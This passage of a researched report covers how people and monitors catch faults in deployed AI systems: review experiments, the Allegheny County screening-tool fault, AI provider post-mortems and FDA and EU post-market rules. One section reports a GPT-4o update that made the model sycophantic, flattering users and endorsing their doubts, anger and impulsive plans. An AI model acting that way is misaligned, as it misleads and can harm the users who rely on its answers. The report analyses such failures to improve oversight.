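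Some studies include no wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, tested explanations only with correct advice. In such a design, an explanation that led people to accept all advice would appear to improve their accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, which let participants change, for example, a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests and watch how the prediction changed. These explanations did not reduce how often people agreed with wrong predictions, compared with a fixed display that colored the important facts. But participants in the tasks about defendants were more likely to call the help useful. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they liked a model's explanations would therefore learn little about whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

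Interviews with 15 people who tried the tasks beforehand suggest one reason. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One objected that a violent offense should make a defendant more likely to violate the terms of release, whereas the model treated it as lowering that risk. The researchers thought the model's pattern might be real, because defendants facing serious consequences may be more careful. If so, the explanation gave the participant a reason to reject a sound prediction.

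Explanations may be more useful for catching data errors. If a model listed a glucose level of 5.5 mg/dL as its main reason for predicting intensive care, a doctor could see immediately that the number was impossible for the patient in front of her. None of these experiments planted such an error. Their results apply to reviewers who must judge whether a model's reasoning is sound, which is harder than recognizing a false fact.

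### Information that the model lacks

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists came slightly closer to the specialists' standard when they had the patient's clinical history. The experiment also varied whether they saw the AI model's predictions, so it can show whether the history helps people use a model's output.

The cases came from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read cases with and without the patient's history, and with and without the model's prediction, in all four combinations. Before starting, they learned how the model worked and saw 50 examples of its output. The model ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. The best statistical combination of the model's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88.

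The radiologists did not achieve this gain. When they saw the predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18.3%, but their estimates came no closer to the specialists' standard. The clinical history was useful in itself, but it made no detectable difference to the effect of the AI, and there was no sign that it helped the radiologists decide which predictions to discount.

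The average combines helpful and harmful effects. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent. They did harm when the model was uncertain, or when the radiologist had already been confident that the disease was absent.

This pattern fits the earlier finding that radiologists treat the model's prediction as independent of their own reading. If the model gives a 50% chance of disease because of a faint shadow that a radiologist has already considered and dismissed, she may wrongly raise her estimate.

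On average, the radiologists gave the model too little weight. This is compatible with the results for clinicians and teachers, because a reviewer may underuse a model that is usually right and still lose accuracy when it is wrong. Telling reviewers to trust the model less would reduce those losses but worsen the underuse.

Agarwal and colleagues consider both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly. This arrangement would make monitoring harder because nobody would review the cases that the AI decided. The hospital would have to find errors in them through audits, later outcomes or statistical tests.

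The accuracy figures depend on the opinion of five specialists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test. If the specialists made the same error as the model, that error would count as a correct answer. The main results held under several other reference standards, including one based on the participants' own opinions. The participants also performed about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so they were probably not unusually careless.

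Paying reviewers for accuracy did not measurably improve their performance either. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus, and half of the people checking emissions figures could earn a small one for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonuses may have been too small, but the results don't support the idea that reviewers miss errors mainly because they aren't trying.

### Rare errors and unannounced changes

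Participants in several of these experiments saw errors far more often than a hospital doctor would. The scored emissions figures were wrong four times in seven, half of the AI predictions shown to the clinicians came from a biased model, and every mark given to the teachers was wrong. In the invented hospital, the model is wrong once in 20 cases. People who see errors often may stay alert, so their detection rates could be higher than those in ordinary work. But a doctor who knows her patient and has used the same model for a year has advantages that participants in a short experiment lack.

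The experiments provide only limited evidence on whether vigilance falls. People checking emissions figures averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have become less careful or learned the task. The software did not record the order of the last seven tables, so Beck and colleagues could not determine whether participants missed more errors toward the end. They also caution that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear. Checking time was also a poor sign of doubt, because participants spent 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 on tables with a right one.

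The radiologists worked for longer. Most read 60 patients' cases, at nearly three minutes each, and one group read 240 over four sessions. They became faster, but the order of the four conditions had no detectable effect on the quality of their diagnoses. This is mildly reassuring about a few hours of work, but it does not address AHRQ's concern about clinicians who have used a model for months and have hardly ever seen it fail.

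The emissions experiment comes closest to testing whether reviewers would notice that a model had changed. The first three figures were wrong for half of the participants and right for the other half. This difference had no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven. An earlier study that Beck and colleagues cite, however, found that users relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may have been too few to change anyone's opinion, and participants who had missed the early errors had little reason to become suspicious.

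A more direct experiment would let reviewers get used to a model with a 5% error rate, raise the rate to 10% without telling them, and record who reported a problem and after how many cases. It would have to be much longer than most of these experiments, because ten cases would contain an average of 0.5 errors before the change and one after it.

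## Incidents in deployed systems and how they were found

Participants in those experiments knew that researchers were testing them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers received wrong risk scores in their ordinary work for about two and a half years without knowing about the fault that caused them. Several groups of researchers have since studied how the workers responded.

### The Allegheny County screening tool

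Allegheny County's hotline received 15,768 reports of suspected child abuse and neglect in 2017. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious kinds. For the rest, a hotline worker and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them decide.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the first version of the county's child welfare screening tool. One model estimated the risk that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the risk of a new report within two years if it did not. Both used more than 100 facts about the family, such as earlier reports, jail bookings and mental health treatment, and gave scores from 1 to 20. The worker saw only the highest score for any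 child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, though a supervisor could still decide against investigating.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault in which some of the database queries behind the score returned zero when the true value was not zero. The model could therefore treat a parent with several earlier reports as having none.

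The county's account suggests a cause, although it doesn't mention the zeros. The system stores new information in temporary tables during a call and moves it to permanent tables later. Programmers had directed some of the tool's queries to the permanent tables, which didn't yet contain that information. The developers had trained the models on finished records, so the problem didn't arise in training. Just before launch, researchers compared the live system's scores with their own, but they used historical cases. Those records were presumably also complete, so the test would pass even with the fault present.

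Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, who later revised *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* with a more careful statistical analysis, recalculated the scores for 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. Of the scores shown to workers, 22% were right, 53% were too low and 24% were too high. Most errors were small, and about 10% exceeded five points. Some mismatches were not faults, because the county's record of who was involved in a case can change between the call and the recalculation.

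The flags were affected more than the scores. The tool should have flagged 2,849 of these reports but missed 1,958 of them (69%). It wrongly flagged only 41.

### What the workers did with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports that had the same score on the screen. When that score was from 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of the reports with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the families investigated in this range, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators who decided on services could not see the score, so it did not influence them directly.

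Workers followed 66% of all the mandatory flags they saw, but only 57% of the wrong ones. This difference is much weaker evidence because only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, which gives the 57% rate a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In the revised analysis, workers appeared more likely to investigate a report with a wrong flag than a similar report without one, and those investigations led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues take these two results as a hint of automation bias, though neither met their standard for significance.

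De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers used other information to override many of the wrong scores. They believe this was possible mainly because workers could still open the county's records, where the values were correct. The fault lay between those records and the model, so a worker who looked up the family would see the earlier reports that the model had counted as zero.

The order of the work probably helped as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, explain that workers heard the caller, had access to the records and entered the details of the report before the tool produced a score. They could usually form an opinion before seeing the score. They also had time, since a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process.

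### Did the workers correct the score or ignore it?

The contrast between 60% and 30% shows that workers didn't simply obey the tool, but it doesn't show that they recognized wrong scores. Workers who ignored the tool completely would produce the same kind of gap. Suppose the screen shows a 13 for two families. The score is correct for the first family, but the second should have had a 19 and got a 13 because the queries missed several earlier reports. A worker who never looked at the score would still be more likely to investigate the second family, because she had read about those reports.

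A better test compares families with the same true score but different displayed scores. Among reports that should have received a mandatory flag, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. If workers had given the score much weight, they would likely have investigated a smaller share of the reports whose scores were too low. This supports the view that they largely ignored the score.

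But the fault did not affect reports at random. Fogliato and colleagues found that reports with underestimated scores were riskier than their recalculated scores implied. These reports had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as correctly scored reports with the same recalculated score. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or to the reopening of an old case. The added risk may have offset the influence of the low scores, which would also leave the share unchanged.

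Other evidence suggests that the tool did have some influence. After its launch, workers investigated 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The flags can't explain the whole rise, because workers saw fewer than a third of those that were due. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these reports still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to a family's history.

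Cheng and Chouldechova estimated that, after controlling for other known features of a report, each additional point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance that experienced workers would investigate. A score of 20 instead of 1 would therefore add about 15 percentage points. At the same displayed score, workers were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate a report whose score was too low than one scored correctly.

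If workers had ignored the score, overestimated reports should have shown the reverse pattern and been investigated clearly less often than correctly scored reports with the same displayed score. The difference was under four points overall, and Cheng and Chouldechova could not detect one among reports without a flag. They suggest that a score that is too high may be harder to recognize, or that workers would rather investigate a family needlessly than miss a child in danger. Either way, human review protected families whose scores were too high less than it protected children whose scores were too low.

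The county corrected the fault on February 1, 2019. In the analyses of reports about Black and white children, each additional point in the displayed score was associated with an increase in the chance of an investigation of about 0.6 percentage points while the fault was present and 1.9 after the repair. One would expect this change if workers relied mostly on the records, because a correct score agrees with the records more often. Workers may also have begun to trust the tool more. But two months before the repair, the county had introduced a new version of the model that took the current allegation into account and came with new default recommendations, so the comparison can't establish why the figure rose.

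Direct observation of similar work suggests that workers give such scores little weight. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20, which they opened after reaching a preliminary decision. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, and the scores had no detectable association with the decisions overall.

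The Colorado teams found scores in the middle of the scale especially unhelpful. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The contrast between 60% and 30% in Allegheny County came from this same part of the scale. Workers there may have had little to override because they learned almost nothing from a 13. The comparison is limited because the Colorado caseworkers decided as a team, had only recently received their tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

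Most likely, Allegheny's workers formed their own opinions from the call and the records, and the score moved those opinions slightly. This protected many children from the effects of the fault, but it is a disadvantage when the tool is right. The county says that supervisors and workers investigated only 61% of the reports that the first version flagged. Many of the others concerned older children whose current situation didn't seem like abuse to the workers, although hospital data confirmed that such children had a higher risk of serious injury. In 2019 the county was considering stronger measures to make decisions agree with very high and very low scores. Such measures could prevent some mistakes by workers, but would also reduce the independence that limited the damage from the false zeros.

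### Whether experience made a difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the workers coped because many had learned the job before the tool existed, in which case newer workers might never develop the habit of interpreting the records themselves. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing the 76 workers into three groups: 11 senior workers who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, 16 junior workers who had started after it and handled at least 300, and 49 temporary or occasional workers.

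All three groups saw similar proportions of wrong scores. Among reports without a mandatory flag, underestimated scores were associated with an increase in investigations of 13.8 percentage points for senior workers, 14.8 for junior workers and 14.0 for the others. The differences between groups are no larger than chance would produce. Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely overall, with investigations rising 1.1 percentage points for each point of the displayed score, compared with 0.8.

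Access to the right records seems to have mattered more than years of practice without a model. But the study covers only the tool's early years, when junior workers sat beside colleagues who remembered the old way of working. It can't show how a hotline would perform after all those colleagues had left.

### Whether anyone recognized the fault

According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the hotline workers were not aware of the fault. But in surveys during the tool's first seven months, nearly three-quarters of the workers who responded said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some told a supervisor or contacted technical staff, and others only checked the available data. Judging by the percentages, only about 18 people answered, but the county had few hotline workers.

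The fault remained for about two years after the second survey. The published accounts don't record who found it or how, so it is unclear whether the workers' complaints helped.

An odd score was poor evidence of a fault because workers had many other reasons to disagree with the tool. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team found social workers disagreed with the tool's scores about one-third of the time. In the Colorado meetings, caseworkers usually attributed surprising scores to what they believed were the tool's ordinary weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or lacking information about the family's present circumstances. Such explanations let workers set aside a wrong score and make a good decision, but give them no reason to report it.

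A caseworker in those meetings said that if a family had already had a child die and the score was not high, there was a problem with the tool. This kind of remark is more useful because it states a specific expectation about how an input should affect the output, and a score that violated it would deserve a technical investigation. Allegheny's workers could not easily form such expectations, because they saw the score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the screen had listed the inputs. They add that workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records, in which case the zeros would have misled them too.

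The same tool had a more obvious fault, which the county corrected sooner, by the end of November 2016. Fogliato and colleagues report that newborns received a score of 0 in the first four months, although the scale starts at 1. It is unclear from the accounts who noticed the fault, but a 0 is obviously wrong because it is off the scale, unlike a 13 that should be a 19.

The false zeros could also mislead anyone auditing the workers' decisions. At the same displayed score, workers were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that white children's scores were more often too high and that the gap almost disappeared once they accounted for the errors. An auditor who knew only the displayed scores might have concluded that the workers were treating the two groups differently.

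### How the county found other problems

The tool's inputs also changed for reasons unrelated to the zeros. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that the definitions and categories of mental health diagnoses changed in the county's source data, and that no information was available for converting the old categories into the new ones. Some diagnoses became much more or less common in the live data than in the training data. Public benefits records had also stopped matching the training data. The second version of the tool, introduced in late November 2018, therefore uses no benefits data and leaves out most of the mental health fields.

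Analysts found the changes in the diagnoses by examining the data by hand. The county says the original design should have included automatic detection of unusual inputs. In April 2019, the county was still building a system to track inputs and send alerts.

Such a system could have caught the false zeros by comparing live data with the training data. The hotline receives about 300 reports a week. If 30% of families really had a certain kind of record and the faulty query found it for only 20%, the gap would be nearly four times the normal chance variation in a week's reports, and the comparison would probably have revealed the fault in the first week. But the zeros appear to have been there from the start, so a detector that compared each month with the previous one would have found no change.

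Performance monitoring would have been slow because the models predicted events over two years. The first complete outcomes became available only in August 2018, shortly before the county replaced the first version. The county could instead have saved the inputs that the model received during each call, recalculated them a month later and looked for differences. This simpler check needs neither outcomes nor a statistical test, and researchers eventually measured the fault in much the same way.

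Another failure began in late 2017, when hotline workers, short-staffed and facing many calls, started sorting reports into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some reports in the least serious pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Everyone who did the sorting knew about it, but the frontline managers did not report the problem. Of all the problems in the county's account, this would have been the easiest for a person to report, because it required no suspicion about the model. The county had no monitoring that could reveal it and says it was lucky to find out. It now tracks how long each report waits for a score and a decision.

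### Language model services

Companies that offer large language models serve the same system to millions of people, so one fault can affect many users on the same day. Two companies have published accounts of faults that reached users in 2025.

Anthropic's post-mortem of September 2025 describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The first began on August 5 and sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem far worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other interfered with how the system selected each next word.

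Users noticed the decline in the model's performance before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It began investigating only late in the month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The company's automated evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems had occurred.

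Users were better at noticing the decline than at identifying its cause. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. It has since promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on the live service. Running them there should help with faults like the first bug, because an evaluation can detect misdirected requests only if its requests take the same route as users' requests.

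On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In early May, it reported that before the launch, the automated evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off.

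The testers were more concerned about tone and style and had not identified sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations used to decide the launch measured sycophancy, so there was no data to support their concerns. OpenAI went ahead because the results were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people enjoy flattery and may give higher ratings when they receive it. The problem became clear after the release, over a weekend of reactions from the public and OpenAI's own staff.

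The change to the model was deliberate, so nobody needed a drift detector to notice it. The difficulty was recognizing that the change was harmful. The expert testers gave the earliest warning, but the company had no rule for weighing a vague objection from a few people against good scores.

### Faults that leave no report

None of these accounts reports that an automated monitor raised the first alarm, but this does not show that monitors are of little use. Allegheny County had no automated alerts while the false zeros were present, so a monitor could not have found them first. Anthropic and OpenAI did have automated evaluations, which failed in these cases, but any post-mortem about a fault that reached users describes a fault that earlier checks missed. If an automated test stops a bad update before release, the developer may have nothing to explain to the public.

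A different distortion makes human review look more effective than it is, because a fault that nobody notices is never recorded as an incident. Suppose a company's systems have 100 faults in a year, 20 obvious to users and 80 subtle. Users find 15 of the obvious faults and 4 of the subtle ones. If the company has no monitors and publishes everything it learns, its record will contain 19 incidents, all found by users. A reader might think that users are excellent at finding faults, although they missed 81.

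The faults that people discover are also atypical. Users soon complain about a model that bothers them, and the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis model in 2020 because of its spurious alerts. If a model stopped giving necessary warnings, users would see nothing to complain about. Most of the missing flags in Allegheny County were silent failures of this kind, and workers could not count flags that never appeared.

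A fault becomes public only if somebody finds it and decides to publish it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults like Allegheny's are common but openness about them is rare. So much is known about Allegheny's fault because the county gave researchers its data. Organizations that keep good records and share them may therefore appear to have more faults than organizations that do neither.

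If two safeguards search separately, an organization can roughly estimate how many faults both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose users find 20 faults in a year, a monitor finds 15, and 6 faults are on both lists. The monitor found 30% of the faults that users found. If it also finds 30% of all faults, the total is about 50. The two safeguards together found 29, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because obvious faults are easier for both to find, which makes the lists overlap more. The calculation also requires a record of what each safeguard found on its own, so it can't be done from accounts that name only the first finder.

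## Post-market rules and what the records show

Most organizations can choose whether to disclose a fault in a deployed model. Makers of medical devices have less choice, because the law requires them to keep records and report some failures to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's rules affect how quickly a manufacturer can update a model and how much outsiders can learn about the model's failures.

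### A plan for updating a device

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, so a manufacturer could have to apply repeatedly to keep a model up to date with new scanners and new patients.

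In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act through section 3308 of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. Section 515C lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with a device. If FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

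- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and deliver the update to users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

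One of the agency's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that analyzes heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the protocol, the new version must reduce false alarms significantly and detect nearly as many unstable patients as the original. Suppose the original detects 90% of them and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the new version detects 89% in a test, the test must still be large enough to rule out a loss of more than two points.

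If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the labeling, informs users and installs it. In a variation on the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because it was not in the plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update of this kind to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on test patients who were not in the training data. The manufacturer also had to compare the two versions in patient subgroups before release.

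### Permission to update without a duty to detect drift

A PCCP lets a manufacturer respond to drift but does not by itself require anyone to look for it. FDA recommends that the protocol list the triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a fixed schedule or observed drift. A manufacturer that retrained its model every January could follow such a plan without running a drift detector. It could also detect drift and leave the model unchanged, because FDA does not consider deciding not to make a planned change a deviation from the plan.

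The guidance recommends monitoring, but a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. FDA "anticipates" that manufacturers will track safety and performance as they make changes. It also suggests that they consider whether they have a plan for monitoring performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. Under Section 515C, FDA can go further for individual devices by requiring a plan to include notification if the device does not function as intended, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

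### How retraining can spread a data error

Retraining a model in response to drift is risky if nobody investigates the cause. In the invented hospital group, one clinic sends glucose readings in mmol/L to a model that treats them as mg/dL. If a detector flags the strange values, the manufacturer might retrain the model on recent records without finding the unit error.

The clinic sends 200 cases a month, and nearly all of them have a recorded glucose below 25. About 12 of these patients need intensive care, the usual 6%. Suppose that five other patients a month really have a glucose below 25 mg/dL, which is life-threatening, and that all five need intensive care. In the new training data, only 17 of the 205 patients with such low readings need it, or about 8%. Going by glucose alone, the retrained model would therefore treat a life-threatening value as only slightly worse than average. One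 clinic's error would now affect dangerously ill patients everywhere, and repairing the clinic's data feed would not correct the retrained model.

The new model could still pass its test. A random test set of 2,000 of the same records would include about 40 cases from the clinic and one patient with truly low glucose. The old model gets about 20 of the 40 wrong. A new model that had learned to ignore low readings might get only two wrong, so it would look clearly better even if it missed the one patient in danger.

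Several parts of the modification protocol guard against this, most directly the data management practices. FDA suggests that manufacturers explain how they will exclude poor records and trace data problems, and whether they have an automated quality check. A rule that compared each glucose value with its unit would stop the error before training began.

The choice of test data is a second defense. FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. The new model's apparent improvement would disappear at hospitals that record the unit correctly, but not among different patients whose records came through the same faulty feed. Even then, the harm could remain hidden, because 2,000 test cases would include only about one patient with truly low glucose. FDA also asks which challenging cases the manufacturer will test. A set of 50 patients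 with severely low glucose would probably expose the harm.

Faulty labels can pass on an error too. If doctors accept a model's wrong outputs and the manufacturer then uses their reports as the correct answers, the next model learns to repeat the mistake. It will also do well on a test that uses the same kind of label. FDA therefore asks how the manufacturer will establish the correct answers and whether errors in those answers tend to occur in the same cases as the device's errors.

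The manufacturer should commit in the protocol to recording any test failure it can't resolve and not installing the new version that failed. FDA also suggests planning how to return to an earlier version, which helps only if somebody notices the fault after release.

### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) summarizes the results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA authorized the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023 and did not finalize its guidance until December 2024, so the three-year average may understate recent use.

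Dabek and colleagues consider the low number of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. The number is weak evidence of how many manufacturers monitor their models, because a company can monitor a model closely and apply to FDA for each change, or hold a PCCP and retrain on a schedule without close monitoring.

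The letter also examined what manufacturers disclosed. It found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. FDA expects all three in every plan, so the missing items may be in the plans but left out of the public summaries. For 74% of the plans, the manufacturer described how it would notify users of changes. Of these plans, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and only 33% included a message in the software's interface.

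Telling hospital staff about model updates matters for both human review and drift detection. A doctor who doesn't know that the model changed last week may take months to learn that its scores now mean something different. A hospital's output monitor may signal drift after a deliberate update by the manufacturer, and staff can't explain the alarm unless they know about the update.

### What American rules require of monitoring

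All medical devices in the United States are subject to general controls, which include adverse event reporting and a quality management system. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. FDA can order a surveillance study after launch for some devices, but no general rule requires makers of AI devices to run a drift detector or compare their model's outputs with later outcomes.

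*AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after launch, points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event. If a model's error rate rose gradually from 5% to 8%, the increase alone would not trigger a report. A serious injury caused by one of the additional errors would, if someone linked it to the model.

According to *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans that detect data drift and respond to safety problems. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, however, and it is unclear how much monitoring FDA could require of them under existing law. In the appropriations law for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave FDA 90 days to report any new powers it needs to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment. The Congressional Research Service reports that stakeholders still disagree over whether FDA needs new powers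 or its present ones are flexible enough.

On September 30, 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, which included performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and the triggers for reassessing a device. In its reply to FDA, the ACR, the professional body of American radiologists, stressed that hospitals should test a device locally before accepting it. FDA leaders had written in a 2024 article that the evidence increasingly favors monitoring AI where it is used. Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, quotes the article in a presentation.

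### Generative AI devices

FDA went further in a discussion paper, released on August 18, 2026, about medical devices based on generative AI, such as chatbots. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes three possible forms of monitoring after launch: periodic benchmarking, clinician review of a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who works for a law firm, has found the agency reluctant to make this trade in practice.

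Benchmarking and clinician review would detect different changes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, so repeating it can reveal that the model itself has changed. This can happen when a device depends on another company's language model, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may need to cover this underlying model as well. If a new drug makes some of the benchmark's answers wrong, repeating the benchmark can't reveal that, but a clinician who reviews current cases may notice.

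None of these measures is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt them. The agency accepted comments until October 19, 2026.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires both safeguards for high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

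Under the two articles, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to competent staff, while the manufacturer must look for patterns across all its customers. The Act also requires the hospital to monitor the system's operation and inform the manufacturer of risks. Neither article specifies a statistical test, a maximum delay or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could have a trained doctor review every output and still not know whether she catches 30% or 90% of the errors.

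These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2027 as their starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed a reform of the medical device law that would also remove medical devices from the group to which Articles 14 and 72 apply directly.

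European device law already requires manufacturers to have a surveillance system and a plan for it. Under its rule on trends, they must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. The rule comes closer to drift detection than a duty to report individual injuries does, because many small failures can add up to a reportable trend. But it still relies on users to recognize the incidents and tell the manufacturer.

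The EU is also moving toward the American approach to updates. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the European equivalent of a new application, unless the manufacturer defined the change in advance. The Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, manufacturers often keep the model fixed after launch because of the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. The reform would add PCCPs to the device law, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. A new disease or an unexpected change in hospital software could still require a new assessment.

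### Surveillance plans, adverse events and recalls

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorized from 1995 to 2023. For 9.0% of the devices, the documents contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study that collects new data after launch. This figure is the source of the common claim that only 9% of AI devices have a plan for post-market surveillance.

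The 9% figure measures disclosure of one kind of study. A manufacturer may monitor its device without saying so in the public summary, or announce a study and never finish it. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many devices are monitored, but it shows how rarely an outsider could find evidence of monitoring in these documents.

FDA's adverse event database covers devices already in use. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another third contained too little information to tell. For example, a monitor that "gave a wrong reading" might have had a loose sensor, a data error or a model that no longer suited its patients.

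Babic and colleagues also studied this database, using reports on devices that FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023. A few products accounted for most of the reports. A lack of reports about a device is weak evidence that it worked well. Babic and colleagues conclude that the system is inadequate for judging the safety and effectiveness of AI devices.

Recalls are better documented, because a manufacturer has to identify a problem before it can correct or withdraw a device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused more than half of them, and about 43% came within a year of authorization. These early recalls may reflect faults present at launch more than slow changes in patients or treatment. But the recall categories are too broad to confirm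 this, since a software bug and a new scanner can both cause measurement errors.

### Checks by hospitals

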